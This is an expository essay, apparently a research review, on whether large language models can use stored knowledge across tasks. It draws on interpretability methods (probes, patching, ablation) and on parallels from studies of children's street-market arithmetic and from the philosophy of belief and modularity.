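# Availability of knowledge in large language models: shared representation, separate stores and fluent output

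## What availability means and how it can be tested in a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), which developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are such models, trained further for conversation. The same model can explain a theorem, fix a script and write a sonnet, all in confident, well-formed language. Perhaps only some of what the model has learned belongs to a single stock of knowledge that it uses for every task, although people naturally assume that all of it does, as they would with a well-read friend.

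Knowledge is *available* to the extent that a system can use it in any task that needs it, including tasks it did not learn the knowledge for. *Siloed* knowledge is information that a system holds but can reach only through some tasks, wordings or languages. Text is *fluent* if it is grammatical, fitting and plausible, regardless of what produced it. *Coherence* is agreement among a system's answers, inferences and actions on the same matter across tasks. The question is whether fluent output on many subjects shows that the system draws on one body of knowledge.

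Fluent output does not logically require a single stock of knowledge. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses intelligently by looking up every remark in a gigantic table of prepared exchanges. It would be perfectly fluent, though no entry in the table would depend on any other. Real models are not lookup tables, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and have a limited capacity for memorising, as Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. But many arrangements are possible between Block's table and a single stock of knowledge. Millière and Buckner describe one such case, a small network that learned the board game Othello from transcripts of moves. Researchers could find the state of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the network's next move changed accordingly. Later work nonetheless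 found no single consistent procedure for tracking the board. The network had a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined result is usually a legal move.

### Four claims about what a model knows

Someone who says that a model knows the capital of France might mean any of the following:

1. The model stores the information somewhere in its weights.
2. A probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train on the network's internal states, can read the information there.
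3. Some task uses the information.
4. Any task that needs the information can use it.

Only the last of these is availability, and evidence for the others often passes for evidence of it.

Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions when asking whether an internal state *represents* something. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient. The state must carry information about the thing; the system must be able to exploit that information; exploiting it must enable robust behaviour that concerns the thing; and the state must play a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. A person who can use the map only to mop up spilled milk cannot exploit the information about streets, whereas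 a person who navigates by it exploits that information but not the information about ink. Availability also requires that the navigator be able to use the map for other tasks, such as settling a bet about distances or writing directions for a visitor.

Even strong models fail to recall many of the facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which covers thirteen models, estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the test facts. Yet these two models failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of the facts directly, and they still missed 11 or 12 percent when they could reason at length before answering. Greater size improves storage more than recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not encoded fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion, and recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining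 errors.

### One invented fact and five tasks

Suppose that a novelist, Lena Hart, has just changed her citizenship from Irish to Japanese. Her name comes from an illustration in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026). She is fictional, so no model can have learned this fact before. Engineers *fine-tune* a finished model on the fact, which means that they continue its training for a while on sentences that state it. The model is then given five tasks that require the fact.

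| Task | Request | Answer that uses the fact | Fluent answer that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | Of which country is Lena Hart a citizen? | Japan | Ireland |
| Asked backwards | Which novelist has just become a citizen of Japan? | Lena Hart | Some other novelist |
| Two-step question | What is the capital of the country of which Lena Hart is a citizen? | Tokyo | Dublin |
| Code | Write a program that shows each author's royalties in the currency of the author's country | Her entry is in yen | Her entry is in euros |
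| Poem | Write four lines about Lena Hart collecting her new passport | A chrysanthemum on the cover | A harp on the cover |

Everything in the last column could be good English, working code or decent verse. Only a reader who already knew about the change of citizenship would have a reason to object to the harp.

A model that answers "Japan" but then gives Dublin, euros and a harp is incoherent and holds the fact in isolation. One that gives Ireland, Dublin, euros and the harp is coherent but out of date. Even a model that passes all five tests may lack a single copy of the fact that it uses generally. Its training text may have contained all five answers, and five separate copies would produce the same output as one copy in general use. A good test therefore uses tasks that the training text did not cover.

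Researchers have closely studied two of the five tasks, the direct question and the two-step question, in real models. Shi fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on altered facts about people and things. The models could repeat the new facts 97 to 100 percent of the time, and before the fine-tuning they already knew 86 to 91 percent of the facts that the second step required. Yet they answered only about 30 percent of the two-step questions correctly without writing out their reasoning. A fair baseline is their performance on facts from their original training, which they chained correctly only 51 to 55 percent of the time. Even the old knowledge was therefore only partly available for two-step questions, and the new knowledge was much less available.

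Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found a wider gap with biomedical and academic facts that were new to the models. For example, a model might learn that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and then be asked which drug targets the genes that embryos express. Across six models, recall of the single facts ranged from 0.97 to 0.998, while accuracy on the chained questions ranged from 0.05 to 0.18.

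The way a fact is presented in training affects how well a model can use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training that repeats one sentence with training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. Models trained on the repeated sentence were worse at applying the fact, combining it with others and reasoning about what would follow if it were false. Varied recall and paraphrase prompts, with no worked applications, cut the accuracy gap from 27.4 percentage points to 5.4, which suggests that the varied training did more than teach the tested tasks.

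All of this concerns facts that researchers added late. Do facts from ordinary training fare better? Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 real facts (capitals, official languages, company headquarters and so on) through 105 saved stages in the training of a model with 7 billion parameters. They tested each fact in six formats, which included filling a blank, answering an open question, choosing among options and judging whether a statement is true. Suppose that every format draws on a single store. Then a fact that the model can retrieve in one format should also appear in any other format at which the model is generally competent. Let E(f, t) be the stage at which fact f first appears in format t, E(f, other) the earliest stage at which it appears in a different format, and E(t) the stage at which the model becomes competent at format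 t. A single store predicts that

E(f, t) ≤ max( E(f, other), E(t) ).

The prediction failed for 47.9 percent of the 1,031 fact-format pairs that could test it, and for 50.3 percent in a model with 32 billion parameters. Facts that the model could first generate usually carried over to the other formats, but facts that it could first only recognise often did not. The failure rate depends on the threshold for counting a fact as retrievable. Under the strictest threshold, the larger model's rate fell to 33.5 percent, so some of the failures may be matters of degree. The successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a fact can emerge in two formats for unrelated reasons.

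### What a transformer does with a sentence

How a model could say "Japan" and then act on "Ireland" depends on how it processes text. Most current language models are *transformers*, which cut their input into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and turn each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of *layers*, 28 of them in the smallest model that Shi used.

Each layer contains two kinds of component. *Attention* heads carry information from one position in the text to another. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention is what allows the numbers at "it" to reflect the class. The other components, multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, work on one position at a time; they transform what they find there and often supply stored facts. Neither kind wipes out what came before. Each adds its result to a running list of numbers at that position, the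 *residual stream*. If h₀ is the list with which a token starts, and aₖ and mₖ are the contributions of attention and the MLP at layer k, then after L layers the stream is

h_L = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L).

The model uses the final state of the stream to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine what it writes next. An *activation* is the list of numbers at one layer and one position.

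A single number in an activation seldom stands for anything a person could name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, reports that a concept often corresponds to a *direction*, a particular mixture of many numbers. The further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present, and adding some of the direction to the activation can push the output towards the concept. This is a useful approximation with known exceptions. Models also appear to hold more concepts than an activation has numbers. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and changing one concept may slightly disturb others.

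This design makes sharing possible because if an early layer adds the direction for Japan at the words "Lena Hart", all the later layers can read it, whether the surrounding text is a question, a program or a stanza. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes the stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. The study uses a method for finding one such direction per vocabulary word. In this report, a *shared representation* means one pattern of activation that stands for the same content in different tasks or notations and that the model uses in each.

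But a model's design does not guarantee that its parts share information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, note that each attention head reads and writes only a small portion of the stream's dimensions, and that the portions of different heads may not overlap. One head can therefore write a fact to dimensions that another does not read. The layers also run in a fixed order, so a component in layer 10 cannot read what layer 25 will add at the same position. On Shi's account, this is roughly what goes wrong in the Lena Hart example. Fine-tuning adds her new country near the output, as a word to say, but the second step of a two-step question uses the country represented in the middle layers, which is still the old one.

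### Probes, similarity measures, patching and ablation

That account concerns the inside of a network, so behaviour alone could not establish it. Researchers test such claims with four main kinds of method, each of which supports a different conclusion.

The simplest test uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. To test whether a model represents the subject of a sentence as plural, researchers collect activations for many sentences, label them singular or plural, and train the probe to tell them apart. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information or something correlated with it. A powerful probe can also succeed by learning chance patterns in the data, so a standard check is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. Failure is also inconclusive, because the information may be present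 in a form too complicated for that probe to detect.

Even a sound probe shows only that information is present in a model, not whether the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right apparatus, one might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would infer that the pond represents the word. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a language model, using a probe trained on trials in which the model had given the wrong answer. The probe recovered the right answer from the last layer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times better than chance.

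A probe may also rely on different information than the model does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true from false statements in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The researchers broke the activations into component features and ranked them by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27 percent of the outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent.

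Similarity measures compare activations with one another. The simplest is the distance between two activations, while others, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare whole collections. CKA measures whether, over a fixed set of inputs, those with similar activations in one place also have similar activations in another. Shi measured the distance between the activation at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" and the one that the original model produces for the name of the new country. At layer 24 of the smallest model, the typical distance was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.79 after it. The model had learned to state the new fact, but the activation needed for the second step had moved slightly further from the one for the new country. A distance cannot show whether the difference affects the output, because two activations may be alike in nearly everything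 and still differ in the one direction that a later layer uses.

Patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", and it answers "Berlin". A third run repeats the Germany prompt but replaces one activation with its counterpart from the France run. If the answer shifts to "Paris", the activation carried information that the model uses for this task.

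Shi applied the method to two-step questions, inserting the original model's activation for the new country at the end of the phrase that refers to it. In the smallest model, this raised accuracy from 0.21–0.28, depending on the training method, to about 0.55. Inserting the activation for the old country or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 0.20. The mechanism for the second step already worked but had been receiving the wrong input. Dai and colleagues instead moved the fine-tuned model's own activation for the first entity in the question to another layer, which added no outside information. Accuracy on chained questions rose to between 0.18 and 0.54. These figures are upper limits because they come from the layers that worked best.

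Dai and colleagues and Shi agree that the model holds the fact and that the second step cannot reach it, but they disagree about why. Dai and colleagues think the right content is at the wrong depth, and when they trained the middle layers to imitate later ones, accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled in one family of models. Shi tried the same remedy and scored 0.23 with the smallest model, against 0.30 for ordinary fine-tuning. Shi argues that the late layers contain a word ready for output, which is the wrong kind of content to copy. The two studies used different facts, which may explain part of the conflict.

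Patching comes closest to testing shared representation when the two runs come from different tasks. An experimenter could take the activation at "Lena Hart" from the direct question and insert it while the model is writing the royalty program. If the program then uses yen instead of euros, the model can use the pattern from the question when it writes code. If nothing changes, the experimenter may have picked the wrong layer or position. A positive result for code would not show whether the model can also use the pattern when it writes the poem.

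Ablation removes something and looks for the damage. The target may be a component of the network or a single direction in its activations. If w is the direction that a probe uses to tell plural from singular, one can delete it from an activation h by computing

h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w.

If the model then starts to write "The keys to the cabinet is", it was relying on what the deletion removed. If it still writes the correct form, the experiment shows little, because the network may have a second copy of the information or another way to reach the same answer. Barez and colleagues state that unchanged performance does not prove that the model did not use the information. Worse performance is also hard to interpret, because many concepts share the same components and a deletion may damage more than its target. Even a deletion that affects only its target shows that the task depends on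 that part, but not what the part computes.

Elhelo and colleagues used ablation to test whether a model keeps separate stores of a fact for different formats. For a given fact and format, they searched for a small set of attention heads and MLP units whose removal would impair recall of that fact in that format and leave everything else intact. In one 7-billion-parameter model, for facts about countries' official languages, removing such a set cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29 to 89 percent. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 percent. Activations from these parts could also restore much of the answer when the researchers blanked out the country's name in the question. This is strong evidence that the formats do not all depend on one undivided record, but it does not show that they share nothing. The search favored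 sets specific to one format, so it would miss parts that several formats share, and some of the parts it found may retrieve a common record without containing it.

### Sharing within a model and similarity between models

Much of the research on similarity instead compares one model with another. According to the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, models that learn independently from similar tasks tend to develop similar internal representations. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which models converge on the same procedures, from a strong version, in which the representations themselves converge. They find the strong version less well supported because the evidence for it consists mainly of similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile.

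Even if the strong version is true and two models encode Japan in exactly the same way, it doesn't follow that either model uses that encoding both when it writes code and when it writes verse. Both might store Lena Hart's citizenship in a form they can use only when asked about it directly. A model could also have an encoding unlike any other model's and still use it in every task. Evidence about availability therefore has to come from comparing tasks within a single model.

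## How people can know something in one setting and not in another

Psychologists have long compared how the same person does on different tasks. *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) reports one of the best-known comparisons, a study of five young vendors aged 9 to 15 in the street markets of Recife, in north-eastern Brazil. An interviewer approached each stall as a customer, asked what various purchases would cost and how much change was due, and then asked how the child had worked it out. Within a week, the same interviewer gave the child a formal pencil-and-paper test of bare sums and short word problems. The questions used calculations the child had already got right at the stall, though some were reversed, so that a subtraction became an addition.

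| Setting | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases at the stall | 63 | 98.2% |
| Word problems on the formal test | 61 | 73.7% |
| Bare sums on the formal test | 38 | 36.8% |

One of the five was M., a 12-year-old who sold coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. Asked for the price of four, M. started from the price of three, 105, added 30 to reach 135, then added the remaining 5 to reach 140. On the formal test, M. had to multiply 35 by 4 and used the routine taught at school: four fives are twenty, carry the two, two and three are five, four fives are twenty. M. wrote 200, having added the carried 2 to the 3 before multiplying instead of after.

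Another child correctly gave a customer 420 cruzeiros in change from 500 for goods that cost 80, but later wrote that 420 plus 80 is 130. When the interviewer asked how, the child began counting aloud in hundreds and soon reached 500. The child could already use the better method, but the written sum did not prompt it.

Carraher and colleagues did not think the coconuts themselves had helped the children, since seeing three coconuts doesn't reveal that they cost 105. Nor did the reversed questions explain the low scores, because the children did slightly better on those than on the others. However, the study tested only five children and always gave the formal test second. The gap between the stall and the bare sums was statistically significant, but the gap between the stall and the word problems was not.

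A much larger study has since found the same gap. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. In Delhi, undercover customers bought odd quantities of two goods from each child, and in each round of purchases at least 96 percent of the children got the amounts right by their second try. Only 15 percent could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard school test. Only 11 percent succeeded when the interviewers read division problems aloud, so reading was not the main obstacle. School skills did not transfer reliably to market problems either. Among 200 Delhi schoolchildren of similar age who did not work in markets, 56 percent passed the division test, but only 51 to 69 percent could work out the amount due in a pretend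 market, even with pen, paper and unlimited time.

Banerjee and colleagues also measured how well the market skill transferred to less familiar sales. In Delhi, 96 percent of the working children solved an imaginary sale of their own goods at their own price. The figure was 88 percent with a new price, 69 percent with a second item, and 61 percent with unfamiliar units as well. Some of this decline reflects harder problems, since a second item adds steps, but the first drop does not, because a new price adds none.

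People do use some knowledge outside the setting where they learned it. The psychologist Geoffrey Saxe (1988), in *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, reported that Brazilian candy sellers who had been to school used limited parts of their school mathematics in their trade.

M.'s poor command of the written routine explains how the error arose. But M. could work out that four coconuts cost 140, and so had everything needed to catch the mistake, yet let 200 stand. The view that M. simply has one good skill and one bad one, and that nothing is siloed, is therefore only partly right.

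### How knowledge gets out of a skill

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith spent much of her career studying how children come to use knowledge outside the skill in which they acquired it. In a study from the 1970s, she and Bärbel Inhelder asked children between about four and nine to balance blocks on a narrow bar. Some blocks had a hidden weight at one end. The youngest children balanced most of the blocks by feel, treating each as a new problem. Children of about six or seven placed every block at its midpoint, and when the weighted ones fell off, they said these could not be balanced. The oldest children balanced both the weighted and the unweighted blocks.

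The children in the middle group did worse than the youngest, although in one respect they knew more. They could apply to any block the rule that things balance in the middle. The youngest children's adjustments worked, but gave them nothing they could use on the next block.

Karmiloff-Smith found something similar in drawing. In a 1990 study, she asked children to draw a house, and then a house that does not exist. Children aged four to six mostly changed the size or shape of a part, or left something out towards the end of the drawing. Those aged eight to ten also added parts midway through and borrowed parts from other things, such as wings. She concluded that the younger children knew how to draw a house only as a fixed sequence of movements, which they could adjust but not take apart. This conclusion may be too strong, because Zhi, Thomas and Robinson found in 1997 that preschool children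 could draw a man with two heads more readily than her account predicts.

Her explanation was *representational redescription*. A child first masters a task with a procedure whose contents are unavailable to the rest of the mind. The mind then re-encodes parts of those contents in a simpler, more general form that other procedures can use. The child can put the knowledge into words only at a later stage. On this account, a child's failure to explain something does not show that the knowledge is confined to the original skill.

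In "The Cognizer's Innards" (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and Karmiloff-Smith applied this idea to the neural networks of the time. They argued that a network could master a task and still hold what it had learned only as part of its way of doing that task. Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, thought the paper made clear what was missing, a model of a mind that enriches itself by re-representing what it already represents. James McClelland had built a network that learned to predict which side of a balance scale would go down. In *Taking Development Seriously*, he recalls that Karmiloff-Smith thought his model left out the more important part, the redescription.

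Under the theory, knowledge must take on a new form before other skills can use it. Carassa and Tirassa objected that this describes how people use knowledge, not how the mind represents it. A child might keep a single record throughout and only learn new occasions for consulting it. The children's behaviour could fit either explanation. Dai and colleagues disagree with Shi in much the same way about newly learned facts in language models.

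### What philosophers require of available information

Philosophers approached the subject by asking what distinguishes a belief from other states that carry information. Stephen Stich's influential answer, in "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978), was that a person's beliefs combine with one another to produce new beliefs, while some other states guide behaviour without taking part in such inferences. Suppose the system a speaker uses to understand sentences stores a certain rule of grammar, and the speaker believes that if this rule is correct, Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If the speaker also believed the rule, they would conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But they draw no such conclusion, even though they rely on the rule in every conversation.

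Gareth Evans drew the same contrast between a rat and a person. A rat that has fallen ill after eating something will avoid that food, but it can do little else with the information. A person who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it, warn a friend or serve it to an enemy. For Evans, a belief by nature serves many projects, including ones the believer didn't have in mind when forming it.

Evans's *generality constraint*, a related requirement on thought from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), is that anyone who can think that *a* is F can also think that *a* is G, for every property G of which they have a concept. Someone who can think that Ann is tall and that Ben is kind can therefore think that Ann is kind. The constraint concerns which thoughts a person is able to have, and does not guarantee that the right one will come to mind. M., for example, was able to have the thought that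 35 times 4 is 140.

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that perception and language depend on *modules*, fast specialised systems that are *encapsulated*, meaning they cannot use what the person knows elsewhere. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. Fodor also held that the rest of the mind has only limited access to a module's inner workings, which is the kind of isolation that interested Stich. He assigned beliefs, by contrast, to central systems, where anything a person knows may bear on any question.

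M. doesn't fit Fodor's account well. Pricing coconuts is a learned and deliberate skill, so it should belong to the central systems, where Fodor expected no such barriers. Karmiloff-Smith's view that modules form gradually during development more easily allows for barriers that come from practice.

Ned Block introduced the term *access consciousness* in 1995. A state is access-conscious if it is ready to be used freely in reasoning and to directly control action and speech. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can correctly guess whether an X or an O is in front of them while insisting that they see nothing. The information affects their guesses, but they do not spontaneously use it to plan or draw conclusions. Block treats subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a state, as a separate matter, and researchers can study availability without settling that matter.

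### Available for what?

All four philosophers describe a state or system that either has or lacks a general connection to the rest of the mind. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that this leaves out something essential, because the same information can be accessible for one purpose and not for another. An ordinary phone book and one sorted by number contain the same listings, but only with the second can a reader quickly find out who has a given number.

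People's memories are often like this. In one of their examples, Jack can say at once that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he cannot come up with her name. Does he believe that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden? If he does, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he does not, he should be able to answer neither. Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of what Jack knows has to say under which conditions he can use it. They do this with an *access table*. Here is one for M.:

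| Condition | Information accessible in that condition |
|---|---|
| A customer asks for the price of four coconuts | Four 35s are 140 |
| A test paper asks for 35 × 4 | No relevant information |

Calling such a person confused leaves out the conditions under which they know something. Suppose one witness to a crime picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist sketch a beardless man, while a second witness picks beardless men but helps sketch a bearded one. Both are confused about the beard, so we have to mention the conditions to distinguish them.

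The idea also has a precise form. In ordinary decision theory, a person has one set of probabilities and uses it for every choice. Elga and Rayo allow a different set for each row of the table. In condition c, the rational act *a* is the one with the highest value of

EU_c(a) = Σ_w P_c(w) · U(a, w),

where *w* ranges over the ways the world might be, P_c(w) is the probability of *w* according to the information accessible in condition c, and U(a, w) is how much the person values the result of doing *a* if the world is that way. If all of a person's information is equally available for every purpose, P_c is the same in every row. A later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, develops the theory and adds a requirement of local coherence, so that a person may hold information that conflicts between conditions while still grasping the obvious logical facts that bear on the choice at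 hand.

The main difficulty is how finely to divide the conditions. If every question gets its own row, the table lists what a person does and explains nothing. Elga and Rayo say the rows should be fine enough to account for behaviour and coarse enough to describe it systematically, which leaves a good deal to judgement. They also make no claim about mechanism. Jack's table would be the same whether he had one memory that is hard to retrieve under some conditions or two memories, one of which has faded. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* stresses a related distinction, between information being divided among separate states of a mind and other explanations of why a person cannot get at it.

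The market studies support Elga and Rayo's view that availability is relative to a task rather than all-or-nothing. There is no good yes-or-no answer to whether M. knows what 35 times 4 is, and the scores in Delhi fell step by step as the problems moved away from the day's trade. But a purely relative view would miss the point, made by Stich and Evans, that a belief can serve purposes for which nobody prepared it. A person who has rehearsed ten answers may fill ten rows of the access table and still be unable to answer an eleventh question, so the number of filled rows is a poor measure of availability. The six formats in which Elhelo and colleagues tested each fact amount to six rows of an access table for a language model.

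### The global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processors, for vision, language, movement and so on, which work in parallel and largely independently. They share information through a *global workspace*, a limited store whose contents they can all read. Making information available to many processors at once in this way is called *broadcast*.

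Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others turned this into a theory about the brain. According to *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), neurons with long connections, which are most common in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex, amplify a selected representation, sustain it and spread it across the cortex. A stimulus too faint for a person to notice sets off only brief activity in specialised circuits. If the stimulus is strong enough to notice, activity rises suddenly after about a quarter of a second and spreads widely, which the theory's supporters call *ignition*. When the stimulus is at the threshold, the same picture or sound sometimes produces ignition and sometimes does not, and intermediate responses are rare.

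In a 2017 paper, Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider used the term *global availability* to mean that a person can recall, act on and speak about information the mind has selected in this way. Dehaene and Naccache restate it as the capacity to select information for deeper and more flexible processing, and they distinguish it from self-monitoring, the capacity to gather information about oneself and reason with it. They also argue that Anthropic's researchers have found representations with a similar role in Claude.

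The workspace theory has had mixed results in the laboratory. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published a 256-participant test of it against a rival theory. The workspace theory predicted a second burst of ignition when a picture disappeared from view, but the researchers generally did not find one.

Global availability in this sense covers only the few things a person has in mind at a given moment, so it is narrower than the availability of their knowledge in general. On this theory, entry to the workspace is all-or-nothing. Most knowledge is outside the workspace at any time, and whether it enters when needed depends on what prompts it. During the formal test, the numbers 35 and 4 were presumably in M.'s workspace, where any process could have used them, but M. still used the written routine. A workspace can spread information widely once a person has retrieved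 it, but it does not ensure that they retrieve the right information.

### Standards for beliefs in a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, apply many of these ideas to language models. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model cannot collect winnings and may have no use for them. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter everything inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask when an internal pattern that seems to mark sentences as true or false should count as a belief. They propose four standards, which a pattern can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

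Accuracy requires that most sentences the pattern marks as true are in fact true, on subjects where the model should know the answer. This is not enough, because many other properties correlate with truth in any convenient set of test sentences. In earlier work, the two philosophers examined probes that had picked out true sentences about common facts more than 80 percent of the time, on a test set without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent.

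Coherence requires that the marks fit together logically and stay the same when a statement is reworded. If the model marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. M. gave both 140 and 200 as answers to the same multiplication, and so does not meet this requirement. Coherence is not enough by itself, since a pattern that tracked what most Westerners believe could pass many of the same tests.

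Uniformity requires a model to mark truth in the same way on every subject, so that one method of reading the pattern works for all of them. Suppose a direction in the activations stands for truth in sentences about cities and for falsehood in sentences about numbers. A researcher could build an accurate probe for each subject, but the pattern would still not be uniform. The requirement is partly practical, because people will want to find out what a model represents as true when nobody can check the answer, as with a job applicant's prospects. A probe tested on cities won't help there unless the model marks truth about applicants in the same way.

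The use requirement is met only if the pattern guides what the model writes. A pattern that a probe can decode but that has no effect on the rest of the network is not a belief on this view, however accurate it is. Patching and ablation are the natural ways to test whether a pattern is used.

Uniformity and use come close to availability but do not guarantee it. A model can mark truth the same way across many subjects without being able to use a particular piece of information across many tasks. For example, it could mark "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan" as true the same way it marks truths about cities and numbers, and rely on that mark when asked about her citizenship, yet still write a program that pays her in euros. Ruling this out requires comparing tasks, for example by patching from the question to the program.

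## The same reasoning written as prose, mathematics and code

One way to compare tasks is to write the same problem in different notations. "Five plus three", "5+3" and a line of Python that prints the sum all have the same answer. A model could reach it through one shared representation of the sum or through a separate method for each notation.

### English words in the middle layers

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that language models share representations in this way. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that part of the brain's temporal lobe combines information from sight, hearing and other senses. On this hypothesis, a language model's early layers turn each kind of input into a common form, the middle layers work on that form, and the last layers turn the result back into Chinese, Python or whatever the text requires.

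If the hypothesis is right, inputs with the same meaning should have similar activations in the middle layers. A similarity score means little by itself, so Wu and colleagues compared matching inputs with unrelated ones. Let h(x) be the activation at the end of a text x. For an English sentence e, its Chinese translation c and an unrelated Chinese sentence u, the prediction is

sim( h(e), h(c) ) > sim( h(e), h(u) ).

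This held on average for 5,260 pairs of sentences in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, most clearly in the middle layers. The result was similar for arithmetic. The activation for "5+3" resembled the one for "five plus three", and it was closer to the one for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value.

Wu and colleagues could not run the same test on code. They considered pairing functions with their English descriptions, but found the correspondence too loose to produce similar activations. The pairs may be to blame, but the activations would also differ if the model represented code and prose differently.

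They tested code with the *logit lens* instead. A model ends by multiplying its final activation by a matrix O, which gives a score for every token, and then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax( O h_ℓ ).

The result shows which words an intermediate activation is closest to. When Llama-3 read Chinese text, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. But the shared representation need not be English. Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, showed the reverse pattern. BLOOM, whose training data had no dominant language, showed no clear preference in its middle layers, although its activations for a sentence and its translation were still similar.

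In a Python list such as `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]`, only a number can sensibly follow the second comma. But on average over 6,923 such commas, the middle layers of Llama-2 gave the word "and" a higher probability than the token that actually came next, as if the list were part of an English sentence. The control words "or" and "not" scored lower than "and". When the model was about to fill in a function argument, its middle-layer representations were closer to the name of the argument's role, such as "end", than to the expression the program needed.

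To find out whether models use this common form, Wu and colleagues altered it. They took equations such as "4=1+3" and, at the plus sign, added the difference between the activations for "two" and "three" in English sentences. At the best setting, the model wrote 2 instead of 3 and then wrote "+1" to keep the equation true in more than 90 percent of cases. The change from 3 to 2 is good evidence that activations from English number words can affect how the model completes an equation. The "+1" is weaker evidence, because by then the 2 was part of the text the model was continuing.

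The code experiment used 159 calls of the form `range(end)`, which counts up to a limit. Adding the direction for "start" and subtracting the one for "end" made Llama-2 write `range(0, end)` in up to 67 percent of cases. But "start" and "end" are also common names in Python programs, so the directions may have come as much from code as from English. Both experiments also changed only a small choice about what to write next, so they don't show that a whole line of reasoning is shared.

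### Eighteen concepts in six forms

Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, tested reasoning more directly. They chose 18 concepts, including the greatest common divisor, transitive ordering, confounding variables, mental rotation and *modus ponens*, the rule that "if P then Q" and "P" together imply "Q". They wrote three examples of each concept in each of six forms (English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps), for a total of 324 texts. None of the texts was verse, so the study has no bearing on poetry. They ran the texts through five models with between 1.6 and 8 billion parameters and recorded each model's activation at the last token of every text.

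Their first measure was *representational similarity analysis*. They calculated the distance between the activations for every pair of texts, then correlated those distances with an ideal table in which two texts on the same concept are at distance 0 and all others are at distance 1. The correlation at the best layer was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL, the smallest model, and 0.20 in Mistral-7B. With a second table, in which texts in the same form were at distance 0, the correlations were 0.43 to 0.53. The models therefore grouped the texts mainly by form.

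The gap between the two scores is somewhat smaller than it looks, because they have different maximums. Only about one pair in 19 shares a concept, whereas one in six shares a form, so perfect grouping by concept would score about 0.39 and perfect grouping by form about 0.64. Mistral-7B reached roughly half of the maximum for concept and four-fifths for form.

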